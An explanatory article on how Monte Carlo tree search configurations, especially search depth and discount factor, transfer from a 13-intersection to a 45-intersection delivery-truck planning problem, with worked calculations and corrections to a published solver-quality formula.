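# Why a solver tuned on small road networks may fail on larger ones: how planning quality transfers across problem size

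## Planning problems, solvers and the meaning of size

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in sequence, where each action changes which ones make sense next. A planning program can steer a delivery truck well through a district of 13 intersections but badly through a town of 45, even though the truck, the rules and the software are the same.

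Small problems take little computation and are easy to check, so they make convenient tests. How well a good result on a small problem applies to a larger one depends on what has grown and what we expect to carry over.

### The delivery truck

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driverless truck that carries doughnuts across a road network to a fixed destination. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the load if it meets the truck. At each step the truck's software picks one of five actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. In the experiments on the two maps, the truck reaches the neighbouring intersection that the software picked with probability 0.7, and otherwise ends up at a different neighbour. The truck earns 2,000 points for arriving, loses 2,000 for meeting the gang, and loses 200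 for every other step short of the goal. Ten of these 200-point losses cancel the reward for arriving.

These rules make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under chance. An MDP consists of states, actions, a transition model and a reward model. In the truck problem, a state consists of the truck's position and the gang's position. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after the software picks an action, and the reward model gives the points. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the truck reached its position.

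A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run, and the usual choice is the discounted total

$$U = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. With $\gamma = 0.90$, the setting on the 13-intersection map, 2,000 points waiting ten steps ahead count for about 697 now. With 0.95, the setting on the 45-intersection map, they count for about 1,197. The two maps in the experiment therefore differ in more than size, which muddies a direct comparison between them.

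The optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total from every state. A solver is an algorithm that takes an MDP and returns a policy, optimal or not. Value iteration, a classic exact solver, repeatedly goes through every state and action until its estimates settle. A modern computer can do this quickly for a few thousand states, but it would take far too long for many robot tasks. Israelsen and colleagues use the truck as a deliberately simple stand-in for those tasks, with the kind of approximate solver they require.

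### One decision by Monte Carlo tree search

That approximate solver is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It doesn't work out a policy for the whole map in advance. It picks one action for the present state by simulating many possible futures, the truck carries the action out, and the search starts afresh from wherever the truck has ended up. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in the textbook chapter *Online Planning*, describe a single simulation roughly like this:

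1. The simulation starts at the present state. In any state that the search has already explored, it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\log N(s)/N(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average total that earlier simulations earned after taking $a$ in state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is how often they took it, and $N(s)$ is the count for all actions in that state together. The square-root term is a bonus for actions with few trials. An untried action gets an infinite bonus.
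2. The solver draws the next state at random from the transition model. The simulated truck may slip onto the wrong road, and the simulated gang moves too.
3. On reaching a state that is new to the search, the solver adds it to the tree and estimates its worth, commonly by a rollout: it plays on for some steps with a simple rule, often random moves, and adds up the discounted rewards. A simulation also stops when it reaches the maximum depth.
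4. The total goes back along the path, and the solver updates the counts and averages of every action on it.

When the simulations run out, the solver returns the action with the highest average.

*Online Planning* works through the arithmetic for 2048, a puzzle with numbered sliding tiles and four possible moves, with $c = 100$. After one trial of each move, the averages are 72 for left, 44 for down, 36 for right and 88 for up. All four bonuses are equal, so up gets the next trial because it has the highest average. A new tile appears at random after each move, and this time up scores 44, which lowers its average to 66. The solver would now play left, but if the search had ended one trial earlier, it would have played up because of a single lucky draw.

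The same example illustrates the effect of $c$. After those five trials, the formula gives about 199 for left, 171 for down, 163 for right and 156 for up. Up ranks last despite having the second-best average, because it has already had two trials and so gets a smaller bonus. With $c = 1$, the bonuses nearly vanish, so the moves rank by their averages and up is second.

So three parameters govern the search, and a solver together with fixed values for them is a configuration.

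- **Search depth** is the number of steps into the future that a simulation covers. The term is less uniform than it looks. In the MCTS package from JuliaPOMDP, an open-source collection of planning software, the depth setting caps the tree while a separate setting governs the rollouts, so depth 10 in one program need not equal depth 10 in another.
- **The simulation budget** is the number of simulations the solver may run before it must act. The truck experiment allowed 100 on the smaller map and 1,000 on the larger.
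- **The exploration constant** is $c$. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, explain that a constant far above the size of the reward estimates makes the search try actions almost evenly, and one far below makes it greedy, so that it keeps returning to whatever has looked best so far.

The right exploration constant therefore depends on the units of the reward. The truck's rewards reach the thousands, and the experiment used constants of 1,000 and 2,000. The JuliaPOMDP package defaults to a constant of 1.0, 100 simulations and a depth of 10, whatever the problem. On the truck problem, a constant of 1.0 would make the search nearly greedy. According to the documentation, though, this basic solver is suited to small state and action spaces.

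Israelsen and colleagues point out that MCTS can get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy with well-chosen parameters and enough computing time. A bad plan on a large map is therefore not evidence against the algorithm itself, because the cause may be a configuration that doesn't carry over from smaller maps.

### What grows when a map grows

"Larger" can mean at least five things for a road network. An instance, meaning one concrete problem with its own roads, start, goal and pursuer, can have more intersections. The goal can be farther from the start, counted in road segments along the shortest route. More roads can meet at each intersection, which gives the truck more choices per step. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, can take more steps. There can also be more states, meaning joint positions of the truck and the gang.

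Each truck position can occur with each gang position, so the number of joint positions, or states, is the square of the number of intersections. A network with 13 intersections has 169 states. One with 45 intersections, about three and a half times as many, has 2,025 states, about twelve times as many. With a second gang, the number of states would be the cube of the number of intersections.

Noise can make an episode much longer than the distance to the goal. On a long straight road where the truck moves ahead one intersection with probability 0.7 and slips back one with probability 0.3, it gains 0.4 of an intersection per step on average. A goal eight intersections away therefore takes about 20 steps, even without detours to avoid gangs. At a penalty of 200 points per step, the truck loses about 4,000 points, twice the reward for arriving.

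Two invented maps show that the measures of size are only loosely related. The first is a single street of nine intersections, with the truck at one end and the goal at the other. The second is a five-by-five grid of intersections, with the truck and goal at opposite corners. The last row of the table is for a map with the same 25 intersections as the grid, arranged along one street.

| Map | Intersections | Distance to goal | Most roads at one intersection | Joint positions | Shortest routes |
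|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street of 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 81 | 1 |
| Grid of 25 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 625 | 70 |
| Street of 25 | 25 | 24 | 2 | 625 | 1 |

The grid has nearly three times as many intersections as the short street, but the distance is still eight. The long street has the same number of intersections as the grid and three times the distance. If a report says only that a planner "works up to 25 intersections", readers can't tell whether it solved the grid or the long street, which are very different problems.

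Which measure of size matters also depends on the solver. Value iteration processes every joint position, including those in parts of town the truck will never visit. MCTS considers only states reachable from the current one, and *Online Planning* notes that these are often fewer by orders of magnitude. Adding twenty intersections on the far side of the goal would greatly increase the work for value iteration but might hardly change an MCTS decision, unless the gang comes from that side. When Israelsen and colleagues model how rewards vary across random networks, they measure size by the number of intersections but add that the starting distances to the goal and the connectedness of the roads are probably relevant too.

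A problem that grows in any of these measures is still the same kind of problem. Israelsen and colleagues define a class of tasks containing every truck delivery that can be posed as an MDP, with any start, destination and road layout. Each delivery is one task in the class. Replacing doughnuts with bread or medical supplies does not change the difficulty, but requiring the truck to save fuel, avoid potholes or keep strictly to speed limits does if the designers did not allow for it.

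A planning problem can also change in kind while the map stays the same. The experiments assume that the software always has the gang's position. With unreliable roadside sensors, it would have to work from probabilities about where the gang might be, and the problem would become a partially observable MDP, which takes more computation to solve. Changes to the rewards matter just as much. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier version of the problem as the escort of a VIP convoy, with an illustrative penalty of 1 point per step and a reward of 1,000 for reaching the exit. The illustration in the later paper keeps the reward at 1,000 but raises the penalty to 100. The convoy breaks even after a thousand steps, so it can wait for a pursuer to pass, while the truck breaks even after only ten and has little time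 to wait. If a planner did well under one penalty and badly under the other, the difference would not be due to the size of the problem.

The distinction between a larger problem and a different kind of problem blurs in one case. A designer may have assumed that the onboard computer is fast enough to find a good action in time, and Israelsen and colleagues list "very large and complex road networks" among the conditions under which that assumption may fail. A larger map may therefore invalidate an assumption behind the design even though the rules of the delivery stay the same.

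### Three things "it transfers" can mean

Suppose an engineer tries search depths of 3, 6 and 9 on a small map, and the truck completes 60, 80 and 90 deliveries out of 100. The engineer chooses 9 and reports that the result transfers to a larger map. This could mean that the score transfers, so depth 9 will still complete about 90 deliveries; that the ranking transfers, so 9 will still beat 6 and 6 will still beat 3; or that the best value transfers, so 9 will still be the depth to use. A dispatcher deciding whether to send the truck needs the score to transfer. Someone choosing between products needs only the ranking to transfer, and someone who copies a settings file into a new deployment relies on the best value transferring, usually without having thought about it.

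If the larger map gives 20, 30 and 40 deliveries, the ranking and the best depth are unchanged, but the score is far lower. If it gives 50, 95 and 90, depth 9 scores as well as before, but the ranking has changed and depth 6 is now best. If it gives 70, 55 and 90, the score and the best depth are unchanged, but the other two depths swap places in the ranking.

An unchanged ranking guarantees that the best setting stays the best only among the values tested. For example, a depth of 25 might do no better than 9 on the small map but complete 85 deliveries on the earlier map where the solver completed 20, 30 and 40. The order of 3, 6 and 9 would be unchanged, but the best depth would now be 25. A test that compared only those three depths on both maps would miss this.

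The score needs the most careful interpretation, because it can fall for reasons unrelated to the solver. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of a network on which the gang's position makes capture certain, so even the optimal policy fails. Deliveries may also be harder on a larger map. A drop from 90 to 40 is evidence against the configuration only if another solver could have done better on the same map, so their measure of solver quality compares a solver's rewards with those of a stronger reference solver. By that measure, the ranking of settings in the truck experiment changed with map size. A search depth of 1 was among the worst settings at 13 intersections but beat depths of 7 and 10 at 45 intersections.

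## The road-network experiment: competent at 13 intersections, inadequate at 45

The finding that a search depth of 1 beat depths of 7 and 10 on the larger map depends on the solver-quality score, which Israelsen and colleagues introduced in 2018 and restated with changes in the 2025 paper. Both papers print a formula that can't produce the scores they report, so the formula has to be corrected before the experiment makes sense.

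### Ability and the chance of winning

Solver quality is one of five measures a machine could use to judge its fitness for a task before starting it. The others are outcome assessment, which concerns how favourable the likely results are, and measures of how well the software understands the user's wishes, how accurately it models the world and how it performed on earlier tasks.

Israelsen and colleagues explain the difference between solver quality and outcome assessment by comparing the solver to an athlete. Solver quality is like the athlete's ability, and outcome assessment is like the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may be so far behind that a win is almost impossible, and a poor and naive athlete may expect to win even though that expectation is not very reliable.

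The 2025 paper calculates outcome assessment from many simulated runs and a threshold, which is the lowest total reward an evaluator will accept for a run. Let $G$ be the average amount by which the total exceeds the threshold, counting zero for runs that miss it. Let $L$ be the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that reach it. The assessment is $(G-L)/(G+L)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. With the truck's rewards, reaching a threshold of zero means arriving within about ten steps without meeting the gang. If half the runs end at +800 and half at −2,400, $G$ is 400, $L$ is 1,200 and the assessment is −0.5.

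A low outcome assessment can result from either a poor solver or a hopeless task. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a truck on a map with several escape routes, using a solver that had stopped before its policy settled. Every run ended with a negative total, and the outcome assessment was −1, the same as on a map where the gang was certain to catch the truck. A better solver would have helped on the first map but not the second. An outcome assessment is therefore only as trustworthy as the policy behind it, whereas solver quality can be high whether or not the truck can escape.

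The 2018 paper left open whether such scores help people. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes a study in which people decided whether to dispatch the truck on 40 randomly assigned deliveries. Showing them solver quality, outcome assessment or both strongly improved their total scores. It had a somewhat smaller positive effect on their trust in the truck and hardly changed how long they took to decide. This is evidence that the self-assessment scores are useful for dispatching, but it doesn't validate any particular value on the scale.

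### From reward totals to a score

Judging a solver requires comparing its policy with another policy. Israelsen and colleagues considered comparing the values that two solvers assign to each state, or the share of all states that their policies cover. Neither works across different types of solver, because MCTS skips many of the states that value iteration covers, and a policy can cover every state and still be bad. But every policy produces rewards when a simulated truck follows it, so the score compares the distribution of total reward from the solver under test, called the candidate, with the distribution from the reference solver.

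The reference can be suboptimal. Israelsen and colleagues suggest using a "kitchen sink" algorithm with more time, memory or processing power than the truck's own computer could provide.

Suppose the reference averages 500 points per run and the candidate averages −1,500. Both have a standard deviation of 1,000, and the reference's rewards across many tasks span 4,000 points.

The calculation begins with the overlap between the two distributions. The papers measure it with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap at all. If both are normal (bell-shaped) curves, with means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ for reference and candidate, then

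$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_R\sigma_C}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_C^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_R-\mu_C)^2}{4(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_C^2)}\right)$$

In the example, the standard deviations are equal, so the square root equals 1. The exponent is −4,000,000 divided by 8,000,000, or −0.5. This gives $H^2 = 1 - 0.607 = 0.393$, so $H$ is 0.627.

A candidate that earns 2,000 points more than the reference is as far from it as one that earns 2,000 less, so the score takes the sign of the difference in means, which is negative here.

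Overlap can also mislead about importance. Take two solvers that average 1 and 2 points with almost no variation. Their distributions barely overlap, so $H^2$ is close to 1, but if rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000, nobody would care about the difference. The score therefore includes a factor $f$, the gap between the means divided by the reward range. In the worked example, $f$ is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. The parts combine as

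$$q = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_R)\,\sqrt{f}\,H$$

which gives $q = -0.707 \times 0.627 = -0.444$. The square root of $f$ is a matter of judgement. The 2018 paper adopts it because the results "make sense" and leaves the best exponent to future studies with users.

The last step squeezes $q$ onto a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the candidate is as good as the reference:

$$\text{solver quality} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5q}}$$

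The candidate in the example scores 0.20. It would score about 0.34 if we used $f$ instead of its square root, so the exact value depends partly on convention.

### A multiplier printed as a divisor

Both papers print $-q/5$ in the last formula, where the version above has $-5q$. They say that dividing by 5 makes the score level off near $q = \pm 1$, but division has the opposite effect. At $q = -1$, the printed formula gives 0.90, so the score has barely fallen, whereas multiplying by 5 gives 0.01, almost the bottom of the scale.

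The table shows both versions for a candidate that falls short of the reference by various amounts, with the same standard deviations and reward range as before.

| Candidate's average shortfall | Score with $5q$ | Score with $q/5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

The printed formula gives scores between 0.90 and 1.10 as long as the gap between the means is no larger than the reward range. Yet the papers report a score of 0.83 for depth 1 on the larger map, and 0.667 for a slightly inferior candidate in an artificial example with a reward range of 5. To produce 0.667, the printed formula would need the two means to be about 60 or more apart, twelve times the reward range. Multiplication produces both scores from gaps of ordinary size.

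The sign also differs between the papers. The 2018 formula subtracts the reference's mean from the candidate's, as above, and the 2025 formula does the reverse, which would raise the bad candidate's score in the worked example from 0.20 to 1.80. The 2018 order must be the intended one, because the 2025 paper's text still gives scores near 2 for candidates much better than the reference, and the candidate in its artificial example scores above 1 where it earns more. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* likewise describes a score that rises as the candidate exceeds the reference.

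The 2018 formula also contains an error. It takes the square root of the difference in means without first taking its absolute value, so the result is not a real number for any candidate worse than the reference. The 2025 paper corrects this. The reported scores fit the corrected formula, so the errors are probably in the printed equations and not in the experiment.

### Reading a score

Even with the formula repaired, $q$ is zero whenever the mean rewards are equal, however different the distributions are. A score of 1 therefore doesn't imply that the two reward distributions are identical, contrary to the papers' description. For example, the truck that ends half its runs at +800 and half at −2,400 averages −800. A truck that ended every run at −800 would score 1 against it, although the first truck delivers half its loads and the second might deliver none.

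Israelsen and colleagues note that a candidate with a lower average than the reference scores even lower if it is more erratic. The same arithmetic raises the score of a more erratic candidate whose average is higher. In the worked example, a candidate that averages 500 points more than the reference scores 1.15 with a standard deviation of 1,000 and 1.40 with one of 3,000. This is odd, because a dispatcher who is worried about losing a load may well prefer the steadier truck.

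The normal curve also fits these deliveries only roughly, because they tend to end in either arrival or capture. When the researchers simulated the optimal policy 10,000 times on one map, the totals formed two separate clusters, with captures slightly more common than deliveries. They acknowledge that the normal approximation can be poor for the truck and give another version of the distance that works directly on histograms.

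The score also depends on the reward range. In the artificial example, the same pair of distributions scores 0.667 with a range of 5 and 0.215 with a range of 0.5. Equal scores on two maps may therefore correspond to different losses of points, and scores measured against different references are even harder to compare. The scores are most informative within one map, where every candidate is measured against the same reference.

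### The two depth sweeps

Israelsen and colleagues ran the truck on each map with a series of MCTS solvers that differed only in search depth. They picked one "good" solver from each series as the reference and scored the others against it. They simulated the reference directly on both maps, so these scores don't depend on a surrogate model, the fitted substitute that is used in the papers when running the reference is impractical.

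| | 13 intersections | 45 intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Depths tried | 1, 2, 3 and so on to 10 | 1, 4, 7 and so on to 28 |
| Reference depth | 9 | 25 |
| Simulations per decision | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exploration constant | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Discount factor | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the truck goes where intended | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Points for arrival / capture / any other step | 2,000 / −2,000 / −200 | 2,000 / −2,000 / −200 |
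| Depths about as good as the reference | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 22, 28 |
| Depths that did badly | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19 |

One passage of the 2018 paper gives the larger map's reference depth as 5, which is another misprint. That series doesn't include a depth of 5, and the rest of the paper gives 25.

On the smaller map, the results seem to improve sharply with depth and then level off. Depths 1 to 3 were much worse than the reference, and from depth 6 onwards, extra depth made little difference. The papers put depths 4 and 5 in neither group.

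On the larger map, the jump in score comes at a much greater depth, though depth 1 did surprisingly well, scoring 0.83. With the spreads and range of the worked example, that would correspond to a shortfall of about 535 points per run, somewhat less than the penalty for three extra steps. Depths 4 to 19 did badly, and the researchers describe 7 and 10 as very incapable. An engineer who tried only depths 1, 4, 7 and 10 on this map would conclude that looking further ahead makes the truck perform worse.

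The researchers suggest that the truck may be hesitating. At depth 1 it sees little ahead and keeps moving. At depths 4 to 19 the search looks far enough ahead to make the truck hold back from the gang, and it loses 200 points for every step it waits. This explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because the truck loses points both when it waits too long and when it drives into the gang. Counts of idle steps and captures at each depth would show how much each contributes.

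### What else changed with the map

The strongest evidence is the comparison within the larger map, where all ten solvers had the same roads, rewards, discount factor, exploration constant and number of simulations. On that map, depths 7 and 10 were poor choices and depth 25 was far better, however one interprets the results on the smaller map. The papers' conclusion from this is more doubtful. They conclude that the depth-9 solver handles the small network well but that its performance doesn't extend to the larger one.

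The researchers never ran depth 9 on the larger map, where their tests skipped from depth 7 to depth 10. This is a small gap, since every depth they tried from 4 to 19 did badly, and a success at 9 would have to be isolated between two failures. Quality can change abruptly with depth, as it did between depths 1 and 4, but there is no obvious reason for a peak at 9.

A larger gap is that the experiment never used the same complete configuration on both maps. The solver that did well at 13 intersections had 100 simulations, an exploration constant of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.90, and all three were different on the larger map. The experiment therefore tests how a search depth carries over when the surrounding settings change too.

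The tenfold increase in simulations is the least worrying change, because the shallow solvers on the larger map failed even with more computing effort than the successful ones had on the smaller map. More simulations improve the estimates of outcomes within the search depth but give no information about what lies beyond it. The budget did favour deep searches in one respect, because the researchers fixed the number of simulations rather than the computing time, and a 25-step simulation can take two and a half times as much work as a 10-step one.

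The discount factor matters more, because raising it increases the value of looking far ahead on any map. If a penalty recurs at every step forever, the share of its discounted total that falls after the first $d$ steps is $\gamma^d$. A search of depth 9 therefore misses 39% of the total when $\gamma$ is 0.90 and 63% when it is 0.95. At 0.95, a search needs about 12 steps to cover the share that 6 steps cover at 0.90.

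The smallest depth known to match the reference rose from 6 on the smaller map to 22 on the larger. By this estimate, the change in discount factor might account for the rise from 6 to 12, and the map and other settings for the rest. The estimate is crude because it assumes penalties go on forever, when they actually stop once the delivery reaches the goal, but it suggests that map size doesn't explain the whole rise.

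The exploration constant doubled to 2,000, which probably suited the deep searches best. At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalties for not arriving add up to as much as 2,890 points over 25 steps, but only about 1,207 over 7 steps. Because 2,000 is large relative to the smaller sum, the depth-7 search may have spent more of its simulations on unpromising actions than the depth-25 search did. This seems unlikely to explain the whole failure, since the search had 1,000 simulations and only five actions to choose from. Tuning the constant separately for each depth would have shown whether it does.

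Two further experiments in the same papers happen to provide a partial check on these changes. They used the 13-intersection map, but with the larger map's discount factor of 0.95 and its 1,000 simulations. The step penalty was 100 points instead of 200, the reference had a depth of 8, and the researchers varied the chance that the truck goes where intended. When that chance was 0.75, close to the 0.7 used in the depth sweeps, depth 3 was only slightly worse than the reference and depth 1 was much worse.

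A higher discount factor and a larger budget didn't by themselves make a shallow search fail badly on the small map. Depth 3 came closer to its reference than it had in the original sweep, where it was much worse. This supports the view that something about the larger map contributed to the failure there. The comparison isn't a clean control, because the lower step penalty also reduces the penalty for waiting, and no solver searched deeper than 8, so a depth of 25 might have beaten them all.

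The same experiments suggest that a shallow search can beat a deeper one even on a small map, depending on the noise in the truck's movements and the solver's other parameters. When the truck went where intended only a quarter of the time, depth 3 slightly outperformed depth 8 on the small map. When the researchers also varied the exploration constant, depth 1 came out slightly ahead of depth 8 at one combination of settings. These comparisons relied on a surrogate model's predictions of the reference's rewards, so small differences deserve caution.

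Noise also limits what we can conclude from one map of each size. According to the 2025 paper, the surrogate model's performance on the small map was volatile whenever the chance of an intended move fell below 0.9, and both depth sweeps used 0.7. The maps also differ in layout and in the positions of the truck, the gang and the goal, and any of these differences could matter as much as the number of intersections. Depth 9 might do well on most other maps with 45 intersections if their routes to the goal were shorter.

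### A reference from the same family

In both sweeps, the reference was one of the MCTS solvers under test. A score near 1 therefore means that a solver did about as well as a good MCTS solver, which may or may not be close to the best possible. On the larger map, depth 1 scored 0.83 relative to the depth-25 solver, which is impressive if the depth-25 solver was nearly optimal but not if it was mediocre.

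Israelsen and colleagues could have compared their solvers with an optimal policy. The larger map's 2,025 states are few enough for value iteration, an exact solver they used elsewhere in the paper to illustrate outcome assessment. Comparing the sweeps with the optimal policy would have shown how much reward was lost at each depth. It would also have shown whether the depth-25 solver could be improved, which a comparison within the solver family can't show.

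If the reference fell short of the optimum, the shallow solvers, which did badly against it, fell even further short. The uncertainty concerns the best-performing solvers and how much the two maps differ in difficulty for a truck that plans perfectly.

The two sweeps are not enough to show that search depth should grow in proportion to the number of intersections, even though the number of intersections rose by a factor of about 3.5 (from 13 to 45) and the depth needed rose by a factor of about 3.7 (from 6 to 22). There were only two maps, and the discount factor changed between them. The thresholds are also uncertain. Depth 4 or 5 may have been nearly adequate on the smaller map, and the researchers tried nothing between 19 and 22 on the larger one.

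An engineer who can test only on the smaller map could be misled by the results for depths 6 to 10. All five depths perform about equally well, and a shallower search takes less computing time, so the sensible choice is 6. On the larger map, however, the two closest depths tested, 4 and 7, both did badly.

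## Search depth and distance to the goal

The simplest explanation for the failures at 45 intersections is that the simulated trips ended before the truck reached its destination, so the solver never counted the 2,000-point reward. An example with a single straight street shows how this happens and why a search of depth 7 can do worse than one of depth 1.

### A street with the goal out of range

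Suppose the goal is ten roads ahead and every move succeeds. As on the larger map, arrival is worth 2,000 points, capture −2,000, and any other step −200, and the discount factor is 0.95. The solver compares waiting with driving straight ahead, and counts no rewards or penalties beyond its search depth.

At depth 7, both plans score −1,207, because driving for seven steps loses as many points as waiting for seven steps. Any other safe sequence of actions would score the same. If there is a 10% chance that the gang catches the truck on the third step of the drive, and capture ends the run, driving averages about −1,305, so waiting scores about 100 points higher. If the gang stays where it is, waiting scores higher again at the next decision, and the truck may wait indefinitely while losing 200 points per step.

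At depth 10, the simulated drive reaches the goal. It averages −416 even with the risk of capture, against −1,605 for waiting.

At depths 1 and 2, the search reaches neither the goal nor the gang, so driving and waiting tie, and a truck that breaks ties at random will at least move. At depths 3 to 9, the search reaches the gang but not the goal, so the truck waits. Scores on the larger map had a similar dip from depth 4 to 19, so the street example supports the guess by Israelsen and colleagues that the truck hesitates at those depths. It also shows that the hesitation doesn't require a flaw in MCTS, since a solver that evaluated both plans exactly would make the same choice.

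Their guess that the truck hesitates is a good explanation for depths 4 to 13 but a weaker one for 16 and 19. With a discount factor of 0.95, 14 steps of waiting add up to a penalty of 2,049 points, which is more than the penalty for immediate capture. A search of depth 16 or 19 with no goal in range would therefore rate a quick capture above waiting to the end, and the truck might even drive towards the gang. This can't happen on the smaller map, where the discount factor is 0.90 and even endless waiting loses no more than 2,000 points.

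### How noise changes the depth needed

If each move along a street succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the truck back one road, a trip takes an average of 2.5 steps per road between the start and the goal. Goals four and ten roads away therefore take about 10 and 25 steps. The distances are illustrative, not measured from the two maps, so the similarity between these step counts and the reference depths of 9 and 25 is not evidence about what happened on those maps.

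The search depth does not have to match the length of the average trip. In the table, the goal is still ten roads away and the risk of capture on the third step is still 10%. The middle column gives the share of uninterrupted trips that arrive within the search depth, and the last column gives how many more points driving earns than waiting, on average.

| Search depth | Trips that arrive in time | Advantage of driving |
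|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | −99 |
| 10 | 3% | −24 |
| 13 | 9% | +92 |
| 16 | 26% | +324 |
| 19 | 35% | +492 |
| 25 | 60% | +870 |

A solver that evaluated both plans exactly would wait at search depth 11 and drive at depth 12 or more. A depth of 12 is less than half the length of the average trip, but even a few early arrivals outweigh the risk.

However, MCTS doesn't evaluate the plans exactly, because its averages include poor actions and random rollouts. Within 25 steps, a truck that always tries to go forward reaches the goal in 60% of trips, while one that moves forward or back with equal probability reaches it in 4%. So MCTS is likely to need more than 12 steps on this street. The number of extra steps depends on how soon it concentrates its simulations on driving forward.

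The value a solver gives to the state where a simulation reaches the depth limit also matters. Israelsen and colleagues don't specify this value for their solver. The street example sets it to zero, but a solver that gave higher values to states closer to the goal could choose to drive even at depth 1.

### A guarantee too loose to set the depth

A standard bound relates the search depth to the quality of these values. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the solver's value for any state at the depth limit, $d$ the search depth and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If the search is otherwise exact and the truck plans again after every step, its expected loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

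$$\frac{2\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

The bound follows from its one-step version, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives as a lemma from earlier work. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a version that allows for model errors and reduces to the same formula when the model is exact. Each further step of exact search multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, because it moves the uncertain values one step further into the future. A search of depth $d$ has $d-1$ such steps before the final choice, so the error in the one-step formula shrinks from $\varepsilon$ to $\gamma^{d-1}\varepsilon$.

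*TD-M(PC)²* also gives a bound for longer searches, with $1-\gamma^d$ in the denominator instead of $1-\gamma$. At a depth of $d=10$ and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, this bound is about an eighth as large. The smaller bound is easy to derive if the planner carries out all $d$ steps of a plan before it searches again, but the truck searches again after each step.

For the truck, the applicable bound is far too loose to be useful. A solver that gives every state at the depth limit a value of zero can be wrong by up to 4,000 points on the larger map, the total penalty for waiting forever. At depth 25, the bound then allows a loss of about 44,000 points, but no policy could lose more than 6,000, the difference between arriving at once and waiting forever. The bound falls below 6,000 only at depth 65, and guaranteeing a loss smaller than the penalty for one step would require a depth of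 131.

One reason is that the bound includes errors that can't affect the decision. If every state at the limit is really worth −3,000 points and the solver values them all at zero, $\varepsilon$ is 3,000 but the ranking of actions stays the same. The error on the street does harm because the solver gives the same value to the starting point and to a state seven roads closer to the goal.

Tighter bounds need more information about the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the model is accurate. For linear-quadratic control, where costs vary smoothly with the state, *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives a bound that depends on the square of the initial error and is likely to be tighter when the search is long. That improvement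 may not carry over to the truck problem, where one wrong turn can lead to a sudden loss of 2,000 points.

The bound is loose, but it contains the weight $\gamma^d$, so the depth needed depends on the discount factor. On the same map, raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the depth that gives the same weight from 9 to about 18.5. To keep the whole bound the same for a given $\varepsilon$, the depth has to rise from 9 to 32, because the denominator also halves.

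*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) mentions a common rule that sets the search depth to $1/(1-\gamma)$. On the smaller map this would give 10, which would have been a good choice. On the larger map it would give 20, which falls between a depth that did badly (19) and one that did well (22). The rule therefore comes close to the right depth without using any information about the roads.

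A low discount factor can also limit a planner that searches far enough ahead. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that gives extra value to informative observations with one that plans for reward alone. On two problems that require several observations, the agents behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.90. At 0.99, the agent that valued information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on one problem and 22 points higher on the other, and most of the change came between 0.95 and 0.99. On a third problem, with only one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every setting. The discount factor thus matters most on tasks that need many preparatory steps, where distance to the goal also matters most.

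### When a deeper search makes worse decisions

In some planning problems, results improve until the search reaches a certain depth and then level off, as an engineer would hope. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes batteries whose profit rises as the planner looks further ahead, until looking further adds nothing. That result assumes perfect information about the future, and the paper treats the best horizon under uncertainty as a separate quantity. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a control problem in which every search longer than some threshold produces a stable policy. The truck's results on the smaller map seem to follow much the same pattern.

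But a plateau isn't guaranteed, even without noise or sampling. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) compares two investments, one whose cost rises steadily and another whose cost alternates above and below it. Which looks cheaper depends on the year the calculation stops, and without discounting the answer keeps changing however long the horizon. A discount rate of 3% settles the choice after about 17 years. If the larger map had alternating stretches of danger and safety, a similar effect could make neighbouring search depths lead to different choices.

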